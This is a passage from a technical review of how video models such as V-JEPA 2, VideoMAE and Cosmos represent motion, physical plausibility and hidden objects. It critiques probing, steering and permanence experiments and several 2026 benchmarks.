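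There is better evidence that direction is spread across many units. Towards the end of the zone, most units in the layers' feed-forward parts respond most strongly to one direction of motion, and their preferred directions together cover the full circle. Neuroscientists call this a population code. Joseph and colleagues found no such arrangement at layer 0, and none for speed.

### Steering the direction of motion

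They then tried to change the direction that layer 8 represents. Let V hold the directions found by the series of probes. An activation x splits into a part inside that subspace, V c, and a remainder x⊥ that the probes ignore. To steer towards a target angle, they solved for new coordinates c* at which every probe gives the target, and replaced x with

x* = V c* + x⊥.

Using all the probe directions brought the decoded angle within 0.5° of the target, while using a single probe left an error above 80°, hardly better than doing nothing. But the method chooses c* so that the probes give the target angle. If the same probes were used to decode the angle, as seems likely, an error close to zero was almost guaranteed.

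A second experiment avoids this problem. Joseph and colleagues fitted the steering probes on 240 videos and a separate evaluation probe on 103 others, then steered the activations of those 103 towards 90°. Before steering, the evaluation probe's readings were 82.9° from the target on average. Steering with 20 probes reduced that gap to 11.9°, while using one to five left it above 50°. This is good evidence that the layer holds many redundant copies of the direction, and that when only a few are changed, the rest outweigh them.

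Both readings come from a probe on the layer that the researchers altered. Nobody passed the steered activations through the remaining layers and the predictor to see whether V-JEPA 2 would now expect the ball somewhere else. The ICML abstract accurately describes steering as a way to change "the decoded direction", but it is less precise when it puts the number of dimensions "orders of magnitude" above what language models need. Steering a language model often takes one direction or a handful, so dozens is one order of magnitude more, perhaps slightly over.

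### Suppressing nearby attention

A different intervention comes closer to testing how the network computes these things. A transformer layer has several attention heads, units that each decide which other tokens a token draws on. In the zone, heads that concentrate on nearby patches and frames appear alongside heads with a longer reach. Joseph and colleagues blocked attention to nearby tokens in those layers of V-JEPA 2 Large, rescaled what remained, and tested three abilities:

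| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | Plausibility (%) | Still images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2 | 33.3 |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Within 1 tubelet in time | 0.94 | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Within 3 tubelets in time | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Both: 3 patches and 1 tubelet | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

The last column shows accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand categories. This accuracy hardly changes while the other two columns fall, so the damage is selective. Plausibility drops to chance when tokens are blocked from the three tubelets on either side of their own. Direction survives each of the milder blocks alone but collapses when both apply, which suggests that the encoder can compute it in two ways, either of which is nearly enough.

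The larger blocks reach well beyond nearby tubelets, however. A clip has only eight tubelets in time, and the block covers a token's own tubelet as well as its neighbours. With a range of three, the block removes 44 of the 64 possible pairings of tubelets, and tokens in the fourth tubelet can attend only to the eighth. Performance on plausibility then falls to chance, which shows that it depends on attention across time in these layers but isn't strong evidence for specialised local heads.

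Photographs are also an easy control. Each clip presumably repeats a single photograph, so the distant tubelets contain the same picture as the near ones, and blocking the near ones removes little information. Classifying actions in moving video under the same block would have been a harder comparison.

Joseph and colleagues take the results as evidence that direction and plausibility share a mechanism. If anything, the table is evidence against this, since blocking three tubelets removes plausibility but leaves direction mostly intact, and the combined block removes nearly all of direction but leaves plausibility well above chance. They applied the blocks only inside the zone, so the experiment also can't show that these layers matter more than others. Testing that would require blocking the same amount of attention at other layers, such as 3 and 18. They describe their own evidence as "coarse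 causal influence", not a full account of the circuit.

### Does the result carry over to IntPhys 2?

Two groups have since probed video encoders on the harder benchmark, IntPhys 2, and come to opposite conclusions.

Musa and colleagues, who include two members of the original team, fitted linear probes at every layer of V-JEPA 2 Large and Giant and VideoMAE-v2 Giant. They scored the probes by AUC, which for plausibility is the probability that a probe ranks a random impossible video above a random possible one. Probes for camera movement scored above 90%, but probes for plausibility stayed near or below 50%, the chance level, at every layer. Musa and colleagues suggest that these representations cannot handle the more complex conditions and varied settings of IntPhys 2.

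Punzo and colleagues, in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, probed each model at four depths with three kinds of probe: linear, a small neural network, and an "attentive" probe that keeps the tokens separate and can relate them to one another. They used IntPhys 2 and a second benchmark, Minimal Video Pairs, which consists of near-identical videos that call for opposite answers. These are their results for the largest version of each encoder, at its best layer:

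| | IntPhys 2, linear (%) | IntPhys 2, attentive (%) | Minimal Video Pairs, linear (%) | Minimal Video Pairs, attentive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |

The IntPhys 2 columns use the strict rule for whole scenes, under which random scoring would achieve about 17% accuracy. On Minimal Video Pairs, a model has to answer correctly for both videos in a pair, which independent guesses would do 25% of the time.

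Every linear score on IntPhys 2 is well above chance, including those for V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, where Musa's team found nothing. The test set has only 51 scenes, which puts the standard error at chance level around five points, and picking the best of four layers raises the scores somewhat. Neither explains a gap as large as 51% against 17%.

A shortage of data can't easily explain the disagreement. Both groups used the same 1,012 labelled videos from IntPhys 2, nearly three times as many as in the IntPhys development set, where the original probes succeeded. They also tested some of the same models, and the linear probes in both studies use averaged tokens. One of the two remaining differences is that Punzo's team compares videos within each scene, which cancels out differences between settings, whereas Musa's AUC mixes videos from all settings, which is harder.

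The studies also differ in how they split the videos into training and test sets. Punzo and colleagues kept all four videos of a scene together. Musa and colleagues describe a stratified 70/30 split but don't mention grouping by scene, and their scores suggest that videos of the same scene were separated. For VideoMAE-v2, the best layer had an AUC between 42.8 and 47.5 on every property and on all of them combined. On pure noise, the best of 41 layers should score above 50. A probe that memorised three videos of a scene and got the fourth wrong would explain the consistently lower scores.

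The probes' training scores are also odd. One V-JEPA 2 probe had an AUC of 25.8 on the videos used to fit it, meaning it ranked them mostly backwards. Another, for downward camera tilt, scored 69.7 on its training videos and 96.9 in cross-validation, though the training score would normally be higher. Because of these problems, the negative result on plausibility is weak evidence that the encoders lack the information. The camera results are more convincing because they come from CameraBench, which has its own training and test split.

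### What the higher scores reflect

The 95% score on Minimal Video Pairs is also weaker evidence than it appears. More than half of the 4,943 pairs that Punzo and colleagues kept come from InfLevel and another 41% from GRASP, the two benchmarks on which V-JEPA's untrained surprise test scored 62% and 66%. The difference is that a probe here learns from nearly 3,000 labelled pairs. The researchers checked that no pair or video appears in both the training and the test set, but both sets contain the same kinds of scenario in equal proportions, so a probe can learn what a violation looks like in each kind. Only 128 pairs test the interaction between two balls, so the score measures very little about collisions.

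The attentive probe was retrained with shuffled labels to check whether it was flexible enough to fit anything. Its score on the pairs fell to between 9% and 17%, which rules out capacity alone as the reason for its success. The test doesn't rule out that the probe relied on cues specific to each scenario, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between those cues and the labels.

Repeating one frame for the length of the clip reduced the attentive probes' scores on IntPhys 2 to chance, so a single frame is not enough to tell possible clips from impossible ones. With the frames in random order, the encoders still scored between 39% and 61%, and V-JEPA 2.1's score did not drop. This makes sense because a clip with one ball in some frames and two in others is suspicious in any order. The matched design prevents a probe from succeeding one frame at a time, but it doesn't force the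 probe to use the order of events. If anything, the experiment exaggerates the importance of order, because the probes were not trained on shuffled clips.

These results only broadly agree with the original finding about depth. The small-network probe on V-JEPA 2 scored 16% on IntPhys 2, which is chance, a quarter of the way through the network and 54% three quarters of the way through. Each model was probed at only four depths, so a sudden jump one third of the way through would look the same as a gradual climb. On Minimal Video Pairs, the same probe did best at the final layer, so accuracy doesn't always decline towards the output.

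The results also do not favour one way of training an encoder. VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, has the highest attentive score on IntPhys 2, and V-JEPA has the highest on the pairs. The V-JEPA 2 figure of 66% is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of almost 12 points, and one run reached 78%. Most differences between the two families at equal size were not statistically significant.

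### Twenty dimensions or two

Alam's steering experiment seems to contradict the original geometry. He applied the same procedure to VideoMAE-base, a 12-layer model, repeatedly fitting a probe and removing its direction. Accuracy fell from 70.1% to near chance after two or three rounds, whereas Joseph's team had needed about 20. He takes this as the reason that pushing along a single direction was enough to control how the model classified motion, although that classification came from his own probe at the same layer.

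The two counts are hard to compare because a probe that starts at 70% can drop much less than one that starts at 90%. The original study shows the same effect. Joseph and colleagues counted one dimension in the first five layers of V-JEPA 2 Large, where plausibility is barely readable, and 15 at layer 8. Alam also compressed the activations to 64 dimensions before fitting. A smaller model may represent plausibility more simply, but these counts don't establish that.

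Alam's accuracy peaks at 70.1% at layer 5, but it is already 69.8% at layer 0, where the original study found chance accuracy. Alam interprets this as a broader zone that starts early. Another possible explanation is his data split, which balanced the labels but allowed clips from the same scene to fall in both the training and test sets.

On an early layer, that produces a predictable error. Suppose a probe has fitted three of a scene's four films perfectly, giving +1 to the two impossible ones and −1 to the possible one. As long as the layer's average is close to a sum over frames, the two possible films must have the same total score as the two impossible ones. The missing possible film then gets

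1 + 1 − (−1) = 3,

so the probe labels it impossible, more confidently than the films that really are. If this happens often, accuracy drops far below 50%, and Alam's rule of reversing any probe that scores below 50% lifts it equally far above. A true 30% would appear as 70%. His table has one figure per layer and doesn't mark which of them he reversed, so this is a conjecture, but it would account for the high score at layer 0. Keeping scenes together and running the probes again would settle it cheaply.

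Alam also trained a separate probe for each IntPhys block and found that the probes' directions were 76° to 86° apart, which he interprets as separate representations of separate principles. But two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of 90°. Each probe had at most 120 training videos, and two noisy estimates of the same direction would also be far apart.

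### Is there a physics engine inside?

Cognitive scientists have long disagreed about how people predict the motion of objects. Some think the mind works something like a video game engine, with one record of each object's position and velocity that it uses for every judgement. Others think people rely on a collection of separate rules of thumb. Joseph and colleagues argue that the second view fits video encoders better, because direction of motion and plausibility occupy unrelated subspaces and controlling direction takes dozens of dimensions.

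The second reason shows that the encoder doesn't store direction compactly, but an engine doesn't require compact storage. It requires one variable that feeds many predictions, and a velocity copied into fifty places can still be that variable if the later computations all use it. Neither the angles nor the number of dimensions can measure whether they do. Steering could test this by changing the ball's direction at layer 8 and letting the rest of the network run. An engine-like model should then change several predictions together: where the ball will be next, when it will come out from behind a screen, and whether a given ending is possible. A model built from separate rules might change only one of them.

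The encoder may also be the wrong place to look. It represents the video it receives, while in the V-JEPA models a separate predictor extrapolates. All the probes and interventions here were applied only to the encoder, except for the retrained predictors, which Joseph and colleagues scored only on surprise. The videos are also limited. A lone ball on a frictionless floor never hits anything, and IntPhys doesn't test collisions. Joseph's team lists contact and force, which physics engines mainly exist to calculate, among the things it didn't examine.

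## What a video predictor keeps of an object it can no longer see

In October 2026 Xie and Alanwar tested V-JEPA 2's predictor by comparing its output for a hidden region with two versions of that region, one with an object and one without it.

### Two worlds with one difference

Each short rendered clip shows a ball moving horizontally at constant speed, against a textured background and below up to four drifting rectangles. Halfway through, the clip splits into two versions, one in which the ball carries on and one in which it vanishes. The versions match pixel for pixel until the split, and afterwards differ only inside the horizontal band that the ball would cross. There are 60 scenes, with five random variations for each combination of four ball sizes and three numbers of rectangles.

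For each scene, the researchers give the encoder E a 32-frame window that starts half a second before the split, but leave out the band's tokens from the split onwards. The predictor P predicts the missing tokens as ẑ. E then encodes both complete worlds to produce z_present and z_absent, the vectors that a perfect prediction would match in each world. The scene counts as "present" if ẑ is closer to z_present than to z_absent around the ball's expected position. The researchers make this decision once per tubelet, or every 0.27 seconds. Both networks stay frozen.

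The decision records only which world is closer. To measure by how much, Xie and Alanwar compute a signed distance,

e = ( ‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁ ) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁.

It is +1 if the prediction exactly matches the world with the ball, −1 if it exactly matches the empty one, and 0 if it is equally far from both.

A prediction can be classified as "present" for reasons unrelated to memory, so the test needs controls. The simplest control applies the same mask to a clip that never contains a ball, so any "present" decisions measure the method's bias. In a second set of scenes, an opaque box closes over the ball, moves or stays put, and later opens. One control for these scenes uses a box that never held a ball. In the other, the exit control, a ball leaves the picture as the box closes. A model that predicts a ball merely because one was recently in view would predict one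 in the box whether the box had closed over the ball or the ball had left the picture.

### Lost in a quarter of a second

V-JEPA 2 comes in three sizes: ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g, from smallest to largest. These are the shares of scenes that count as "present" for ViT-H, by time since the ball was last visible:

| Seconds hidden | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
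| Moving ball | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Moving path, no ball drawn (control) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stationary ball | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Moving ball, 90% of the context also hidden | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

The prediction is closer to the world with the moving ball in 55 of 60 scenes in the first tubelet, but in none of them one tubelet later. The ball disappears from the predictions of the other two model sizes almost as fast, and a bigger ball doesn't stay in the predictions longer.

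The collapse reflects a small change in e, which moves only from +0.014 to −0.030 over the same 0.27 seconds. The prediction goes from very slightly nearer one world to very slightly nearer the other, and nearly every decision flips because all 60 scenes shift together. Without any ball, e is −0.094 at that point, so the prediction still contains a trace of the ball. The difference between e with and without the ball persists in every tubelet until the end of the window, almost 3.5 seconds after the ball disappears.

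Errors unrelated to the ball pull e towards zero, so Xie and Alanwar also measure where the prediction falls on the line between the two worlds, with 0 for the empty world and 1 for the world with the ball. ViT-H's prediction is at 0.48 after 0.27 seconds and at 0.33 after 2.93 seconds, while the control stays around 0.14. On this scale the prediction fades slowly from just below the midpoint, without a sharp drop after the first tubelet. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that whether the model has lost the ball depends on the measure. They lead with the decision because it reflects what another system would get from the predictor's output.

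V-JEPA 2's training loss further complicates the interpretation because it penalises absolute error, which is minimised by predicting the median of the possible outcomes, not their average. If a ball has a 40% chance of being at a spot, the best output for that spot is background. A predictor with only a rough estimate of the ball's speed could therefore output background all along the path, even if its activations still encoded the ball's existence. This can't explain the failures with a stationary ball, which has only one possible position.

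### Where the object survives

ViT-H does better with stationary balls. From half a second on, it places the ball in 41% of scenes on average, against at most 7% for the control. ViT-L places it in 16% and ViT-g in 13%. All three predictors do worse than copying the tokens from the last view of the ball, which would score 97% or more.

The bottom row of the table is a more important exception. In the main test, everything outside the band stays visible, whereas V-JEPA 2's training hides about 90% of the picture. Xie and Alanwar therefore ran a version closer to training. They hid one block of the picture in every frame, along with a random 90% of the rest, and let the ball approach the block for 2.1 seconds. ViT-H then kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but ViT-L and ViT-g still lost it within 0.3 seconds.

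One explanation is that the predictor fills a gap using what is visible next to it at the same instant, and uses the past only when little else is available. Another experiment is consistent with this. When the researchers left the last four frames of the band visible, with the ball in them, the prediction changed only in the adjacent tubelet. The predictor did not place the ball in the gap, although the ball was visible before and after it. The explanation remains a hypothesis, because predictors that the researchers later trained on synthetic scenes with similar masks kept a moving ball for 1.6 seconds.

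Neither version of the test quite matches planning. In planning, the model must predict a future in which every region is unknown, so it has no visible neighbours from the same instant to copy. The 90% result suggests that ViT-H might do better in planning than in the main test. Xie and Alanwar did not test the version of V-JEPA 2 that takes a robot's actions as input.

### What reaches the predictor's output

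The encoder and the predictor differ most clearly on objects hidden in boxes. A probe on the encoder identifies a closed box's contents almost perfectly, but the same probe finds the ball in only 2% of the predictor's outputs after half a second. The comparison with the two worlds gives nearly the same result. When the box is moving, 5% of results are "present" after half a second and none are after two seconds.

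A probe trained on one network's output may fail on another's. In *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that a probe trained on real features does not work unchanged on predicted ones, even though the predicted features retain spatial information. A similar mismatch could lower the 2% figure, but it probably doesn't fully explain it. In the first tubelet after a moving ball disappears, the encoder's probe finds the ball in 68% of ViT-H's outputs. It never finds one when the clip contained no ball, so the probe can work on predicted vectors.

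Xie and Alanwar also fitted a new probe to the predictor's output, and it distinguished boxes that held a ball from both controls with at least 99% accuracy at every delay. So the output differs according to what happened to the ball, but not in the way the encoder represents a visible ball. A planner that compares predicted vectors with encoded images would therefore treat the box as empty. A planner trained on the predictor's own output might detect the ball, though nobody has tried this here.

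The encoder's success is also limited because its 32-frame window includes the moments before the box closed, so it doesn't have to retain information from frames outside the window. The same limit applies to the results of Yin and colleagues, who gave ten frozen models video from a camera moving through still rooms and trained probes to locate an object that had left the view. The average error in the object's direction was 45° for V-JEPA 2, 36° for VideoMAE and 65° for DINOv2, a still-image encoder, compared with 90° for random directions. Models did well if their activations also revealed the camera's position, but representing the visible scene accurately helped much less. Locating a still object behind the camera mostly requires tracking the camera, which is a different problem from predicting what a box contains.

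### Pixel and token predictors

To find out whether predicting learned vectors causes the loss, Xie and Alanwar adapted the test to two other kinds of model. VideoMAE reconstructs pixels, so they compared its reconstruction with the pixels of each world. The large version kept the largest ball for 0.3 seconds and smaller ones for less time or not at all. An early version of this test was misleading because VideoMAE rescales brightness within each patch, which makes any flat-coloured object look like a featureless patch. As a result, the method classified a plain ball as "present" in most scenes that had never shown one. Giving the ball a checked texture fixed this.

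For Cosmos-Predict1, the researchers calculated the difference in log probability between codes that show a ball when the box opens and codes that show an empty box, then subtracted the same difference for each control. With a stationary box, the evidence for the ball exceeded the exit control by 20.7 nats (natural-log units) after about one second and 18.7 after two. With a moving box, it was 2.7 and 10.3 nats below the control at the same times.

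Cosmos had apparently learned to expect a ball somewhere, without tying it to the moving box. The moving box scored 20.1 nats higher than a box that had never held a ball, but Cosmos gave a ball at least as much probability in the exit control, where the ball had left the picture instead. These results come from 30 scenes per condition at a lower resolution than Cosmos was trained on, so they don't settle how well autoregressive models handle containment in general.

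### Training, and what IntPhys rewards

A short training run corrects the failure, at least on the test's own scenes. Xie and Alanwar trained only the predictor, using rendered clips in which a ball enters a box that later opens. The 3,000 training steps took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Before training, ViT-H predicted the ball in at most 17% of scenes when the box opened. Afterwards it predicted the ball in 100% of them, even after 2.93 seconds, and in at most 2% of control scenes. With natural video as the background, it predicted the ball in 85% to 97% of scenes.

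ViT-H's accuracy on IntPhys also rose, from 84.2% to 93.3%. To test whether this gain showed that the model had learned permanence, the researchers trained further predictors on similar scenes without the masks that hide the inside of the box. In one version the objects moved normally, in another nothing moved, and in a third every object jumped to a random position in every frame. The table shows the share of scenes with the ball "present", followed by IntPhys accuracy under two scoring rules, one using a fixed context of two frames and the other using the lowest surprise over several context lengths.

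| Training of ViT-H | Moving ball, 1.07 s | Ball in a closed box | IntPhys, two frames (%) | IntPhys, lowest surprise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | at most 0.17 | 84.2 | 70.0 |
| Ball in a box | – | 1.00 | 93.3 | 91.4 |
| Moving objects | 0.88 | at most 0.30 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| Still objects | 0.18 | at most 0.30 | 93.8 | 90.6 |
| Randomly jumping objects | 0.58 | at most 0.30 | 88.7 | 91.0 |

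Training on moving objects raised the IntPhys score as much as training on boxes did, but the predictor trained this way still lost the ball in the box. Training on still objects gave nearly the same score under the two-frame rule, and that predictor also lost moving balls. Even training on scenes in which no object persisted from one frame to the next added 4.5 points, so about half of the gain can come from familiarity with rendered scenes. How much of the rest comes from persistence depends on the scoring rule, because the still and jumping versions differ by about five points under one rule and score the same under the other.

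For these models, a higher IntPhys score does not mean better memory for hidden objects. Training can widen the gap in error between impossible and possible videos in several ways. Xie and Alanwar suggest, for example, that a predictor trained on jumping objects may make smaller errors when an object jumps in a test video. Their conclusion applies only to their own models and two scoring rules. Their version of the lowest-surprise rule also does not reproduce the much higher published scores. On IntPhys 2, training on boxes made no difference.

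The jumping objects also raise a problem for the hidden-ball test itself. A predictor trained only on objects with no continuous existence still kept a stationary ball in at least 88% of scenes and a moving one in 95% after half a second. It can hardly have learned permanence from such clips, but it may have learned what flat, computer-drawn balls look like, or learned to copy recent content into a gap. If so, part of the released model's failure could also be due to unfamiliar graphics. Xie and Alanwar concede that their test can't separate persistence from these alternatives on this renderer, and that doing so would require a different renderer or real video.

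Training on natural video gives some evidence that the failure isn't built into V-JEPA's method. After another 16,000 steps with the usual kind of mask, this time training the encoder too, ViT-L kept a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. It improved little on stationary balls. When training also included masks that hide a region only from some point onwards, the predictor instead kept stationary balls but tended to freeze moving ones where they were last visible. The researchers don't know which difference from the original training was responsible.

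### A coin in a closed hand

Xie and Alanwar first tested V-JEPA 2 on films of magic tricks. The model's prediction error tracked the amount of motion and, beyond that, was unrelated to the moments viewers rated as surprising. For a more controlled test with real hands, they pasted a coin onto an open palm in first-person videos where the hand then closes and reopens. In one version the coin stays in the hand, in another it disappears 0.8 seconds before the hand closes, and the third has no coin at any point.

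Here the encoder itself loses information about the object. A probe on the hand's tokens detected the coin with 75% to 89% accuracy while the palm was open, but only 56% to 59% once it had closed, not far above guessing. When only the predictor was trained on two of the versions, with and without a coin, it learned a shortcut. It then predicted a coin in 75% of the reopened hands that still held one, but also in every reopened hand that no longer did.

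Training the encoder as well, on all three versions along with the box scenes, removed the shortcut. On eight new events, the model predicted the coin whenever it had stayed in the hand and never otherwise. It did about as well on four events from two people who were not in the training videos. But only five of these twelve events include a version with the coin removed, too few to estimate how reliable the result is. On hands from magic films, the model separated the two outcomes much less clearly, predicting a coin in 56% of cases where it had stayed and in about 40% where it had gone.

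This training also lowered IntPhys accuracy to 27% and 31% in two runs, far below chance. The models that best kept track of a coin in a hand had the lowest IntPhys scores in the study. They may also have become worse at other tasks, such as recognising actions, but the researchers did not measure this.

### Training a video generator on hidden objects

*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger attempt to train permanence, in a model that generates video. The dataset, WROP, comes from 150 programs that produce animations in the 3D software Blender. Ninety concern permanence and 60 concern solidity, which includes barriers, falls and collisions. In one program, a ball sits under one of three identical cups on a turntable. After half a turn, the cup covering the ball has to lift and reveal it. Each clip has 60 frames of input and 60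 to predict, split just before the decisive event.

The team trained a 16-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA's Cosmos family on 1.5 million such clips and compared the result, PWM-WROP, with 13 other systems on 300 questions. Twenty people chose between pairs of videos without knowing which system made them. PWM-WROP came third, with an Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses, as in chess) of 1,680, behind two systems tied at 1,724. Among the four systems that directly continue a video, it led by over 220 points, equivalent to winning about 78% of direct comparisons.

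It ranked first or third in each of the three permanence categories, including third for containers, but only eighth for collisions. Training on keyframe animations of contact evidently helped less with physical causation than training on hiding helped with permanence. The category rankings are rough because the whole study has only 361 judgements between different systems, and the smallest category has 36, spread across 14 systems.

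The design can't show how much of this performance comes from object permanence. All the test items come from the same 150 programs as the training clips, so PWM-WROP had trained on every type of scene thousands of times. The comparison omits the obvious baseline, the Cosmos model before this training. Seven of the competitors are editing systems that repaint the input frame by frame and, by Zhang and colleagues' own account, can't show what happens after the input ends. Raters also judged naturalness and fit to the text prompt together with permanence. Training on the same graphics without persistent objects might have improved the ratings too, and Xie and Alanwar's jumping-objects result shows why a control for this would be valuable.

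### When the camera looks away

If something happens to an object while it is hidden, a model has to update the object's state as well as remember that it exists. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called WRBench. A typical prompt describes a cat jumping onto a bed. The camera turns away, and the cat should be on the bed when the camera turns back. The researchers generated 9,600 videos with 23 models. In most of the videos, the target never left the view or never came back clearly enough to judge, which left 2,073 usable returns.

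A vision-language model then answered yes-or-no questions about each video, and its probabilities for the right answers were used to compute a score from 0 to 1. The models that most often brought the target back scored between 0.60 and 0.66 for its state on return. Changes of place were easier than changes in the object itself, such as folding a blanket or tipping something over. Gen3C, which stores a 3D record of the scene, scored 0.71 for changes of place and 0.56 for changes in the object. Lu and colleagues conclude that these systems retain where things were but have no way to record what has changed since, and that larger models won't fix this. In one family, moving from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.62.

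That last comparison is weak because it rests on roughly 70 usable clips for the smaller model and 90 for the larger. The low scores alone also don't establish the broader claim that events stop when the camera looks away, because many of these models render the event badly even in full view. In 14 of the 23 models, the state score is higher after the camera returns than while the target is in view, although the two averages cover different clips, so this doesn't mean that hiding the target helps.

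*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) supplies the missing comparison between hidden and visible processes. Its benchmark has 225 tasks in which a process such as pouring or burning continues while cardboard, darkness or a turn of the camera hides it. No model's success rate reached 10%. Two of the best generators, Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, carried the process forward in an average of 84.6% of cases when it was visible and 17.4% when it was hidden. This is much better evidence that hiding a process makes the models stop advancing it. Camera-controlled models almost never advanced a hidden process, and in the paper's tests, adding a memory module made scenes even more static.

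Both benchmarks use a vision-language model as the judge. *World Observer* (2026) objects that such a judge can rate whether a reappearance looks natural but can't verify where an object actually went. Lu and colleagues partly answer this with human ratings. Across 136 pairs of clips, people and the automatic score disagreed outright about the returned object's state only eight times. This is stronger evidence that the score ranks clips correctly than that any single verdict is accurate.

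Lin (2026) argues in *Persistent Computational State* that the software that runs the models is partly to blame, because it often discards a model's internal state between requests. This could matter a great deal for interactive simulators, but it matters less when a model generates the entire turn away and back in a single request. In either case, finished videos can't show whether the state was missing from the network or was present but didn't affect the picture.

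### Memory by design

Researchers have long had another option, which is to build the memory of objects into the architecture. ADEPT (2019) maintained a probabilistic record of each object, and PLATO (2022) learned from separate inputs for each one. As Traub, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations*, point out, both relied on being told which pixels belonged to which object. Their own model, Loci-Looped, learned to separate objects itself, although it did need a picture of the empty background. It keeps a "slot", a small set of numbers, for each object and updates it by the rule

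new state = α · observed state + (1 − α) · predicted state.

The network learns to set α for each slot. When an object goes behind a screen, α can fall to zero, and the slot then runs entirely on its own predictions until the object reappears. In robotics, *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2023) used a tracker to keep a list of objects, including hidden ones. A robot with this list could plan to place one object beside another that it couldn't see, while a model with only implicit memory failed.

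*SCOUT* (November 2026), a planning system, still uses this approach. It gives each possible object seven numbers: three for position, three for size and one for the probability that it exists. It reserves some slots for objects that no camera can see. *HERA* (2026) instead adds a memory module to a frozen V-JEPA 2 predictor. Its accuracy on IntPhys 2 rose from 52.6% to 54.4%, a gain of nine pairs out of 506.

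Explicit memory is easier to inspect, but it doesn't reveal every hidden object. *Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) compared two designs in a simulated room of sliding blocks. One, FloWM, stores learned features in a map of the floor and shifts them at five built-in velocities. The other, a tracker, stores each block's position and velocity as plain numbers. A simple probe that reads one map cell at a time found 66% of the out-of-view blocks in FloWM's memory, and a larger probe that reads the whole map found 89%. The larger probe was evidently doing some of the locating itself. The tracker found 91% without a probe.

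FloWM's built-in velocities don't cover diagonal motion, and it found 4% of the blocks that moved diagonally, or 11% after further training. The tracker still found 93%, but it lost nearly all blocks that moved at twice the usual speed until the researchers added that speed to its list. The tracker also received information from the simulator that no robot would have, namely which pixels belonged to each block and roughly where each visible block was.

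## Whether video generators hold physical knowledge that their videos do not show

Video generators often break physical laws. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) tested six generators, including Sora, Runway and Pika, and found that they predicted real physical events poorly. Newer systems have since replaced these, but a physically wrong video from any generator doesn't show whether the network lacks the relevant information or has it in activations that don't affect the picture.

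In June 2026 Esmati and colleagues argued that video generators "know more than they show". A linear probe on a generator's activations could distinguish possible from impossible test videos, but a linear probe on the generator's compressed video input could not. In November Ghorbani objected that such a comparison measures only how easily a probe can extract the information, not whether the model holds anything its input or output lacks.

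### Running a real video backwards

To probe a generator on IntPhys, Esmati and colleagues ran its sampler in reverse, looking for the noise from which it would have produced each video. Exactly undoing the sampler's step from time t_k to t_k+1, where v is the network's velocity, would mean solving

Z_k = Z_k+1 − Δt · v(Z_k, t_k).

The unknown Z_k is on both sides, once inside a network with over a billion parameters, and solving for it would take many runs of the network at every step. The researchers instead compute the velocity at the point they already have:

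Z_k ≈ Z_k+1 − Δt · v(Z_k+1, t_k+1).

This works if the velocity hardly changes during a step. Suppose the latent Z is a single number and the velocity v equals Z. A forward step of size 0.1 goes from 1 to 1.1, and the approximate step back goes to 1.1 − 0.11 = 0.99 instead of 1. With a step of 0.5, the forward step reaches 1.5 and the step back reaches 0.75. The error of one step grows with the square of its size. Fewer steps are needed when each is larger, so the total error grows roughly in proportion to step size.

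With 100 steps, running the sampler forwards again from the recovered noise reproduced the original video with only minor flaws. While running the sampler backwards to recover the noise, the researchers recorded the output of every transformer block, averaged it over all tokens, and trained a linear probe on it to label each video possible or impossible. They did this for small versions of Wan (1.3 billion parameters), CogVideoX and LTX (2 billion each).

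### What the probes could read

At the halfway point between noise and video, probes on Wan classified 81.27% of individual videos correctly, averaged over all blocks and the categories of IntPhys and InfLevel. The same average for V-JEPA 2 ViT-L was 71.36%. All three generators beat all four encoders tested, and Wan's best block reached 88.9%. Probes on the clean latent scored 50%. Esmati and colleagues concluded that the transformer constructs the physical signal while it denoises, though no part of its training requires one.

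The lead over V-JEPA 2 is hard to interpret because the figures are averages over blocks. An encoder whose probes score 50% in the first third of its blocks and 82% in the rest would also average 71%, and Joseph's team found roughly that pattern in V-JEPA 2. A lower average may therefore mean that the signal becomes readable in later blocks, not that it is weaker. The ranking also depends on the type of probe, since *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* found LTX-Video behind V-JEPA and VideoMAE with attentive probes.

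Among the generators, accuracy fell as the transformer's vectors got wider, from 1,536 numbers per token in Wan to 2,048 in LTX. Esmati and colleagues suggest that a narrow network has less room for texture, so physical information makes up more of its activations. They treat this explanation as tentative because it rests on three models. LTX, the widest, also did best in their IntPhys 2 results, which counts against the explanation.

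With 20 reverse steps instead of 100, the recovered noise still produced a faithful video, but probe accuracy on Wan fell from 0.82 to 0.57. A more accurate way of taking the 20 steps restored part of this loss. The researchers infer that the physical information belongs to the exact path between noise and video, and that a coarse path with nearly the same endpoints loses it.

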